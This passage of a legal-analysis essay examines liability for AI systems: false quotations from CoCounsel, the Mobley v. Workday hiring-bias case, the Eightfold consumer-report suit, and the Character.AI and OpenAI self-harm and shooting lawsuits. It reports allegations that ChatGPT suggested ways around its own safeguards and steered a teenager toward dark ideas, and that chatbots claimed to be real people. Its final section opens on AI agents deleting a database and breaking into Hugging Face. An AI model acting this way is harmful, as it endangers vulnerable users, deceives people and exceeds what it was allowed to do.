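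Professionals have the strongest excuse for relying on an AI tool's false statements when the tool was made for their work. According to Atherton's list, CoCounsel, an AI assistant from the legal research service Westlaw, reportedly generated false quotations in *United States v. Farris*. Using a product from an established legal publisher is more sensible than relying on a general chatbot for case law in 2026, after years of publicity about invented citations. A lawyer using such a product could reasonably suppose that the publisher had checked the quotations against the judgments in its own collection.

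The publisher is also well placed to check quotations. A program that searches a judgment for a quoted sentence is simple to write, and one program would protect every lawyer who uses the product. The maker of a specialist tool may therefore be the cheapest cost avoider for false quotations. But judging whether a genuine quotation supports the argument requires someone who understands the case, and the lawyer can easily open the judgment in the same database. It makes sense, then, for the court to hold the lawyer responsible for the filing. If only the lawyer is responsible, however, the publisher has little reason to write the program unless its customers complain or leave.

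### Who can afford to check

The cases differ in who adopted the statement and in whether the person who received it had a reason to check.

| Case | Who stood behind the statement | Did the recipient have a reason to check? | A practical check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Air Canada, as part of its website | No | The airline compares the chatbot's answers with its policy page | Air Canada paid C$812.02 |
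| Munich publishers | Google, as its own content | No | Google compares the summary with the linked pages | Injunction against Google |
| *Walters* | Not the deciding question | Yes, because of warnings and his own doubts | The journalist reads the lawsuit | OpenAI owed nothing |
| Invented citations | The lawyer who signed | Yes, as a professional duty | The lawyer looks up each case | Courts sanction the lawyer |

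Finding an error can take much longer than checking one answer. Moffatt could have clicked a link in seconds, but nothing in the chatbot's answer suggested that this link was worth clicking. A general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help users decide which answers to check, because it applies equally to every answer. If one answer in ten is wrong and each check takes five minutes, a user needs an average of 50 minutes to find one error. If one in a hundred is wrong, it takes more than eight hours. As systems improve, people therefore sensibly stop checking, and general warnings become less useful.

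A specific warning is worth much more than a general disclaimer. Riehl could tell which answer to doubt, and why, because ChatGPT had replied that it could not open his link. A company that can detect when its system lacks a source should get more credit for saying so at that moment than for a permanent line of small print. But a warning only helps readers who can act on it, and a child or somebody in a mental health crisis may be unable to, as plaintiffs allege in the suits over chatbots and self-harm.

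In the clinic case, a notice that the chatbot's replies were not medical advice would have helped the software firm's defence more than it helped the patient. She had about as much reason to trust her clinic's website as Moffatt had to trust Air Canada's. A message saying that the assistant had no access to her prescription, with a button to reach a nurse, would have given her a reason to check the reply and a quick way to do so.

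## Hiring software: can the vendor be liable as well as the employer?

Job applicants rarely see what screening software concluded about them, so they can't check it. Derek Mobley, unlike many applicants, at least knew the name of a software firm, because employer after employer sent him to a platform run by Workday, a California company that sells human resources software. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

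### A hundred rejections

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the allegations of Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Starting in 2017, he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, allegedly had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

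Mobley relied mainly on three federal statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (which covers race), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three prohibit intentional discrimination. He also alleged *disparate impact*, which means a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to.

Congress aimed these statutes at employers and at employment agencies, which find workers for them. Workday argued that it was only a software vendor, and so was neither. If Workday is right, a rejected applicant has to sue each employer separately, with a single rejection as evidence in each case.

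### How a vendor becomes an employer's agent

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent. An agent here is somebody who acts on another's behalf, not an AI agent. The argument has four steps:

1. Each statute defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer.
2. Several federal appeals courts have held that a third party becomes such an agent when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring.
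3. Rejecting applicants, or choosing who gets an interview, is part of hiring.
4. Workday's customers allegedly handed that function to its software, which takes part in the decision and doesn't just apply the employer's criteria mechanically.

If all four steps hold, Workday counts as an employer under the statutes and is liable for its own discrimination. Only the fourth step depends on facts that Mobley still has to prove.

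Lin used two examples to limit the theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its program has no part in choosing whom to hire. The same goes for an email provider whose service delivers the rejections. She saw no reason to distinguish software that takes part in that choice from a person reading résumés in an office. If the law distinguished them, employers could hand discriminatory decisions to software and leave applicants with little recourse.

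She also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without the agency theory, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. The graduates could still sue the employers for disparate impact, but they couldn't recover compensatory or punitive damages, which Title VII allows only for intentional discrimination, and the vendor that planned the screening would not be liable.

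Workday could challenge this theory on appeal. In ordinary agency law, an agent acts under the control of the person it represents. Lin, however, relied partly on the customers' lack of tight control over Workday's tools, reasoning that holding only the customers liable would not be enough to make Workday comply with the law. That is a good reason to make vendors liable, but it also makes Workday look less like an agent in the usual sense.

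Mobley lost on several other points. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. She also dismissed a California claim for aiding and abetting discrimination.

Lin found that his rejections, together with his allegations that the tools relied on biased training data and personality tests, plausibly suggested a disparate impact, which was enough at this early stage. She compared his record to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics. That comparison is generous to him, because any other weakness in his résumé would count against him every time. The record is also weak evidence unless we know how often other qualified applicants get through. If they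 had a 5% chance each time, fewer than one in 100 of them would be rejected 100 times in a row, but at a 2% chance about one in eight would be.

### From one applicant to thousands

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide *collective action*, which people must choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers everyone aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and was "denied employment recommendations". Workday suggested that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason not to tell those affected about it.

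Certification was easy to get at this stage, because a judge mostly asks whether the plaintiffs have plausibly alleged a common policy, and the only consequence is that possible members receive notice of the case. After the parties have exchanged evidence, Workday can ask Lin to look more closely and break up the group. Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gave March 7, 2026 as the deadline for joining. By April, Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) was referring to thousands of plaintiffs.

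Applicants can expect less help from the government than when the case began. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these statutes, supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the suit. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order left private suits like Mobley's as the main way to bring disparate impact claims under federal law.

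### The rulings of 2026

The plaintiffs' lawyers also wanted to represent a class of applicants. In January, the judge said that evidence suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Workday then challenged the age claim itself, arguing, according to HR Dive, that the age statute protects only existing employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have read the statute that way, but a 2017 decision in Lin's own district held that it covers applicants too. On March 6, Lin sided with the applicants. She also found fault with a disability claim and with new claims under California law, but let the plaintiffs rewrite them. The lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, and thought press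 coverage had made too much of it.

Lin allowed the rewritten claims to proceed on June 22. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she accepted that California law could apply, even to applicants living elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, in which California's highest court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. She dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck a theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

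In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she found an appeal would not end the case any sooner. Workday can raise the point again after a final judgment. If the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Lin, then agrees with the Seventh and Eleventh, the whole federal collective would lose its claim, even if Workday is an agent. The California claims matter partly because they might survive that result.

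No court has yet found that Workday's software put anyone at a disadvantage, or that any employer delegated a hiring decision to it. Lin has ruled only that the plaintiffs may try to prove both. Her rulings don't bind other courts, and there appears to have been no trial or finding of liability as of early December.

### Who could find a biased score

One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and an application, compares them and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday, the developer, designs the comparison. The employer, as the deployer, writes the posting, decides whether to turn the tool on and chooses what to do with applications rated "low". The applicant supplies a résumé and sees only the outcome.

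A vendor can detect bias much more easily than an employer can because it can combine data from many employers. Suppose a tool rates 50% of younger applicants "good" or better, but only 45% of equally qualified older ones. An employer with 200 applicants in each group would see 100 good ratings for younger applicants and 90 for older ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time, so the employer would have very little evidence of bias. A vendor that combined data from 100 such employers would see 10,000 good ratings against 9,000, a gap that chance could not plausibly explain. The vendor would still have to compare applicants for similar jobs and estimate their ages, perhaps from graduation dates.

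Workday does test for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality protected the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to arrange their testing the same way. One argument for the protection is that a company may decide not to test if it expects the results to become evidence against it, just as a carmaker might stop logging its drivers' lapses after *Benavides*. But when the results are secret, an employer choosing software can't use them to judge a vendor's fairness.

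Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday holds the data, but the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it from customers on demand. Some of the other organisations the plaintiffs had asked for data told them to get it from Workday. With each side of the contract directing the plaintiffs to the other, Beeler urged the parties to work out a solution. She did order Workday to produce its own workforce reports, because it uses the same AI tools to hire its staff and the reports might show what it knew about any disparities.

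### Two excuses

Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. It says they can use, ignore or switch off its AI features, and that the software doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. But Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and promised to save time by "automatically dispositioning" candidates, which includes rejecting them.

Lin added that software can take part in a decision without making the final one. Suppose 500 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 60 applications rated "strong". The recruiter formally rejects the other 440, but the software's ratings determined which applicants those were. If the recruiter reads all 500 and glances at the ratings afterwards, Workday has a much stronger defence.

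The answer is also stronger on causation than on agency. An application can pass through Workday's platform without its AI scoring it if the employer has turned the feature off. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests automation, but that might be a simple rule the employer wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence. In that case the software would be closer to Lin's spreadsheet. Workday's name appears on every application either way, so its presence in all of Mobley's rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. He needs records showing which employers used which tools.

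An employer that bought a finished product and can't inspect the model can still face a disparate impact claim, which requires no knowledge or intent. Nor is the employer excused from checking what the software does. It could submit 1,000 pairs of invented résumés to a test vacancy, with the two in each pair identical except for the graduation year, and compare the ratings without seeing any code. This test would catch crude bias based on graduation year but miss bias based on subtler signs of age, such as a long career.

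The reply is stronger as an argument about cost. If the test costs $10,000 and 1,000 customers each run it, they spend $10 million to find a fault that the vendor could have found for $10,000. For bias built into the scoring, the vendor is probably the cheapest cost avoider, and the agency theory gives it a reason to act. Employers are better placed to find bias they introduce themselves, for instance by asking for "recent graduates" in a posting or ignoring older applicants' good scores. They would still be responsible for that bias if the vendor were liable too, because an agent's liability is added to the employer's.

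### Eightfold and the law of consumer reports

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik took a different route when they sued Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Towards Justice) relies on the federal statute that governs credit reports and background checks, along with California laws. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they allege that Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five, and discarded low scorers before a human saw their applications.

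The plaintiffs argue that each score is a consumer report, so applicants were entitled to know about it, see the information behind it and correct mistakes. Eightfold allegedly offered them none of this (Rumage, 2026). The plaintiffs don't claim that the scores were biased. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and Chevron, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), but the plaintiffs sued only Eightfold. The case began in a California state court, and Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists it in the same federal district as Mobley's.

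| | *Mobley v. Workday* | *Kistler v. Eightfold* |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statutes mainly cover | Employers, their agents and employment agencies | Companies that compile reports on people, and those who use the reports |
| What brings in the vendor | Employers handed it part of the hiring decision | It compiled and sold reports on applicants |
| Must plaintiffs prove a biased result? | Yes | No |
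| What the vendor could do to comply | Find and remove the bias | Disclose the reports and correct errors |

Consumer-reporting law covers a vendor directly, so Kistler and Bhaumik don't need to show that Eightfold acted as anybody's agent. Their difficulty is showing that Eightfold's predictions meet the law's definition of a consumer report. Congress passed the statute in 1970, and Eightfold can argue that a prediction of how well someone fits a job is software output for one customer, not a report about a consumer. That argument would be weaker if Eightfold did gather information from outside the application. A tool that only compares an applicant's submitted résumé to the job posting, which is how Workday describes Candidate Skills Match, looks less like a background check.

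A vendor could comply with one statute without fixing the problem the other addresses. Eightfold could show every applicant an accurate file and still score older people lower, and Workday could keep unbiased ratings secret. But an applicant who could see the score would at least know whether software had rated the application, which Mobley is still trying to establish.

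## Chatbots and self-harm or violence: Character.AI, Google and OpenAI

The case against Workday depends on whether Workday, as a supplier, took part in its customers' decisions. Megan Garcia raised a similar question about Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by the startup Character Technologies. Other families have since sued OpenAI. Because OpenAI trains its own models and runs ChatGPT itself, their cases depend less on the role of suppliers and more on what the user did.

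### An app that counted as a product

According to Garcia's complaint, the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and up. Users talked to "Characters", many based on fictional people. Sewell came to feel he was in love with one, spent more time alone and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of Garcia's claims go ahead (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, 2025). At that stage she had to accept the complaint's facts as true, so she decided only whether those facts, if proved, could make the defendants liable.

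The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, and strict liability in Florida requires a defective product. Courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products, and one court had rejected a claim that a video game inspired a player to stab someone. Conway relied instead on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver, allegedly distracted by the company's app, hit the plaintiff. The app counted as a product in that case because the complaint was about how it worked, not about any idea it expressed.

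Conway applied the same distinction to Character.AI, treating it as a product only for claims arising from defects in the app. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks or any way to exclude indecent content, and Characters programmed to stutter and appear to be typing. What the Characters said about sex or suicide was closer to the ideas that product liability law does not cover, but she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's design.

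This line will be hard to draw for language models, because a company's training largely determines what its model writes. One test is whether the complaint would still make sense if the chatbot had used different words. A complaint about missing age checks would pass this test, unlike a complaint about a single remark. Garcia also alleged that many Characters insisted they were real people, a complaint that falls somewhere between the two.

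The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining what made it expressive.

Florida law was an obstacle to the negligence claim because a defendant there ordinarily has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Conway nevertheless found a duty because the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, so a warning to parents can matter even if a child would ignore it.

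### Why Google stayed in the case

Google did not release or run the app. Character Technologies' founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. According to the complaint, they wanted to release it in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing in 2023. In August 2024, after Sewell's death, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's model and rehired both founders.

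Garcia's first argument was that Google had supplied a component. The rule that Conway applied makes a component supplier liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
- The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

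Conway let the claim continue because she found that Garcia had alleged enough involvement by Google. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. Conway accepted that using technology similar to what Google had published would not make Google a supplier.

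The point about computing power is the weaker part of this reasoning. A factory can't run without electricity, but the power company doesn't help design what the factory makes. Google's alleged contribution of the model matters more, but Garcia would have had to prove it. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said the company did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it".

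Garcia's second argument was that Google had aided and abetted the startup's wrongdoing. For this, she had to show that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product and substantially assisted it. Conway found that research by Google's own employees into the dangers of its models could support an inference that Google knew. On assistance, she distinguished *Twitter v. Taamneh* because Google had allegedly tailored its services to the startup's needs. In that case, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided the terrorist group ISIS by letting it use the same service as everyone else.

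Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that Conway couldn't consider evidence of what happened after 2021. If Google believed that it or the startup had dealt with the early concerns, it may not have known that the app was defective. This seriously weakens Garcia's second argument, which requires more than carelessness about the danger. It matters less to her first, because a supplier can be strictly liable for a defective component without knowing about the defect.

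### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle several lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Tech Justice Law Project's *January 2026 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2026) confirms that Garcia's case was one of them. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it contained anything from Google, or how the two companies should share the blame. Conway's order doesn't bind other courts, and the free speech question is unresolved.

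Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants Congress to impose a duty of care on chatbot companies, reports in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that Disney opened the bidding for a licence to the company's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of the staff. That bid is less than 1% of the value of Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI.

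A claim against a supplier can matter a great deal when the company it supplied goes bankrupt. If each company owed only its own share of the damages, as Tesla did in *Benavides*, a family could collect the supplier's share but would have to compete with other creditors for the bankrupt company's. The aiding-and-abetting claim could be worth more, because courts have traditionally held someone who knowingly helps with a wrong liable for all the harm it causes.

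### A general-purpose model behind an interface

Most developers are less closely tied to their customers than Google allegedly was to Character Technologies. In the clinic case, the developer sold the software firm access to its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's program send requests to another's.

Under the first part of the component rule, the patient would argue that the model itself was defective because it confidently gave wrong doses in the developer's own tests. The developer would answer that it sold a general tool and the software firm chose to offer it to patients without a filter. A valve that works with water isn't defective just because a buyer installs it in an acid pipe. This defense would be weaker if the developer had advertised the model for medical use, or if the wrong doses were common enough to endanger ordinary users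 too.

The second part of the rule requires substantial participation. Conway cited a case in which a company designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court held that this collaboration alone was not enough. Selling the same API access to every customer involves even less collaboration.

| What the supplier did | Is it liable for the finished product? | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
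| Published technology that another firm imitated | No, because it supplied no component | Conway's order |
| Designed car seats together with the carmaker | Not for that alone | The Saturn case |
| Allegedly contributed AI technology and tailored computing | Possibly, but the case settled | Conway's order |
| Sold standard access to a general-purpose model | Probably only if the model itself was defective | The rule's first part, untested for APIs |
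| Helped a customer fine-tune the model or write its instructions | Possibly, if that work created the defect | The rule's second part, untested for APIs |

A car seat's maker loses control of the seat on delivery, but a model offered through an API usually runs on the developer's computers during every conversation, and the developer can alter it or cut the customer off. If supplying computing power counted as participation, almost every API developer would be participating in every customer's product, and the word "substantial" would mean very little. A more sensible test would be what the developer knew about a particular customer's product and what the developer did to shape it.

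### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI built and ran the whole product, so the component rule was irrelevant.

The Raines claim that ChatGPT's design was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology against requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

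If true, this allegation would help show that a safer design was practical. It wouldn't settle what that design should do, since a blunt refusal does little harm when somebody wants song lyrics but could leave a suicidal teenager more isolated. A better design might stop discussing methods, keep encouraging the user to contact a person, and make a helpline easy to reach. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI outlined plans to refine its blocking and make emergency services easier to contact. Over a year later, the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT for Teens still didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

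The Raines also claim failure to warn. OpenAI could be liable for not telling users and parents about a danger it knew of, even if no safer design existed. The Raines would still have to show that a warning would have changed what someone did. As in Garcia's case, the parents may have been the people most likely to act on a warning.

### Misuse and the terms of use

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Its terms barred people under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and barred using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

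The last two points are OpenAI's best arguments. If Adam ignored repeated advice to seek help, a jury might doubt that one more message would have saved him. A long history of suicidal thoughts also makes it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. But neither fully rebuts the design claim, because a product can offer good advice in one reply and do harm in the next.

Misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms of use weaken this defence, because a company that forbids using its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that some people will try. The argument that a user bypassed a safeguard is stronger, and Mukherjee and Chang would let a developer avoid liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable protections. However, the Raines allege that ChatGPT itself suggested a way around its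 safeguards.

The terms are even weaker as a contract. Minors can usually cancel contracts they have made, Adam's parents are suing partly over their own loss, and someone shot by a ChatGPT user never agreed to the terms.

OpenAI's marketing may also undermine its age rule. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, mainly alleging that it had no basis for claiming its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. A parent who saw those ratings would have had little reason to check the terms of use for a warning.

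The misuse argument fits some cases better than others. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and questions about faith. His family's lawsuit alleges that after he mentioned a book about a Stoic philosopher, the chatbot introduced dark ideas without being asked. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, 2026). Discussing philosophy is hardly misuse, though the word count doesn't prove that these words caused his death in April 2026.

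### What judges have decided about OpenAI

The rulings so far are mostly about procedure. In February 2026, a California court ordered 12 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. One judge can now manage the questions the cases share, but each family will still have to prove what happened to its own relative.

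By December there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, as Character Technologies argued about its app. Winning that point would defeat the strict liability claims but not the negligence claims, which also apply to services. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI is liable for a death.

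Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection has never fit chatbots well, because a chatbot's replies are not another user's posts.

### Two duties to warn

Lawyers use "duty to warn" for two obligations. A manufacturer may have to warn customers about its product, as in Garcia's claim. Someone who learns that a person is dangerous may have to warn the police or the likely victim. The second is an exception, because American law doesn't generally require people to protect strangers from somebody else's crime.

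The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). According to Reuters reporter Jones, the lawsuit claims that the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, discussed mass shootings with ChatGPT and asked when the student union was busiest, and that the chatbot didn't flag or escalate the conversations. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, and in June sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly aiding and abetting mass shooters, among other claims.

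In September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit over the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

"Could not have known" can mean that no employee read the conversations, or that a careful reader would not have seen the plan. The first would be a poor excuse if a reasonable company would have used software to detect such conversations. The second would be a strong defence, but testing it requires the transcripts, because a question about a building's busy hours is innocent from most students but looks suspicious after a series of questions about shootings.

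### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI reviewed the suspect's conversations and banned the account before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, but says it saw no credible, imminent threat. In seven lawsuits filed in April, families claim that the account had been flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). They argue that OpenAI was negligent not to tell the authorities, and that ChatGPT was defective because it neither challenged the shooter nor directed her to real-world help.

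The closest precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company isn't a therapist, has no professional training in judging danger, and may not know whom a user intends to hurt. But the court's reasoning depends partly on the therapist having information that the victim lacks, and OpenAI also had such information.

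Knowledge changes what a company can reasonably do:

| What the company knows | Example | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Some users will be suicidal or violent | Any popular chatbot | Safer design and general warnings |
| Software has flagged a conversation | A possible threat that no person has read | Limit the replies and have a person review them |
| Staff have reviewed the account and banned it | Tumbler Ridge | Consider telling the police, and try to stop the user returning |
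| A person at risk has complained | A stalking victim | Suspend the account promptly and preserve the logs |

The last row resembles an April 2026 case in which a woman said her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her, and a San Francisco judge ordered that his account stay blocked. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on April 8, when it first heard about the situation. Her lawyer said the company had refused to act for months. OpenAI responded well to the complaint if its account is right, but if the lawyer is right, it failed to act on a specific warning, which would be much harder to excuse than failing to spot the danger itself.

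Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had used ChatGPT, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause his estate's case while hers was pending (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). One reason was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and what it knew about self-harm may differ from what it knew about harm to others.

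A duty based only on actual knowledge would discourage companies from reviewing accounts. OpenAI's review of the Tumbler Ridge account is now central to the case against it, while a company that never looked could say it knew nothing. *Tarasoff* partly avoids this problem because the duty also depends on what the therapist should have concluded. A similar rule for chatbots would require courts to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

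### The cost of watching everyone

Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 80 of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users would flag 72 attackers and about 80,000 innocent people. Reporting every flag to the police would be of little use, because only about one in 1,100 would identify someone planning an attack.

If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the innocent users and missed no attackers, about 800 innocent people and 72 attackers would remain. That is about 11 mistaken reports for each correct one, which the police might well consider worthwhile. But the reviewers would have read tens of thousands of private conversations, including those of novelists, worried parents and people describing violence they had suffered. People with violent or suicidal thoughts might also stop talking about them if they expected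 the police to come.

This is a good argument for reporting only cases that a person has reviewed and found serious, but a much weaker one against other precautions. A company can make its chatbot less likely to romanticise death or help plan violence without an employee reading anyone's messages. Only the provider can make such changes for every user at once or see patterns across millions of conversations.

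### How much blame belongs to the user?

The best objection to holding a chatbot company liable is that a person made the final choice. That person may also have found the same information elsewhere, in which case ChatGPT might not be a but-for cause of the harm. The argument about choice is strongest when an adult carefully plans a murder and weakest when the user is a child in crisis, whose judgment the chatbot may have affected.

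No jury appears to have divided fault between a chatbot company and a user. A lawyer quoted in *California Cases to Watch in 2026* says this type of litigation "has not been tested". *Benavides* is the nearest comparison, but McGee was careless, whereas a gunman intends harm.

The same division of fault could lead to different awards in Soelberg's two cases. Suppose a jury put 60% of the fault on him and 40% on OpenAI, and valued each death at $10 million. His estate would recover $4 million, because his share of the fault reduces its award. Adams was blameless, and California makes each defendant liable for all of a victim's economic losses but only for its own share of losses such as grief. If $2 million of her family's loss was economic, OpenAI would owe that plus 40% of the other $8 million, or $5.2 million in total.

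State law may matter even more after a shooting. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California appeals court let a jury assign 75% of the fault to a man who had attacked a bar's customer and 20% to the bar for its poor security. Florida's highest court took the opposite approach in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), holding that businesses sued over a shooting in a shopping centre's car park could not reduce their liability by shifting fault to the gunman. Florida legislators changed that rule for property owners in 2023. If the old rule still applies to other defendants, a jury that found OpenAI negligent over the Florida State University shooting could not reduce the company's share by blaming the gunman.

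## AI agents that act on other people's systems

In the lawsuits over shootings, OpenAI can argue that a person chose to act on what ChatGPT wrote. That argument works less well for an *AI agent*, a system that can run commands, fill in forms and delete files once somebody has given it a task. People still make the important choices, but they make them earlier, when they decide what the agent may do and which systems it can reach. Four companies had made such choices before an agent deleted a database belonging to a company called PocketOS. Responsibility could fall on the agent's maker or its user in Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, but only on OpenAI when its own agents broke into Hugging Face.

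### A database deleted in nine seconds

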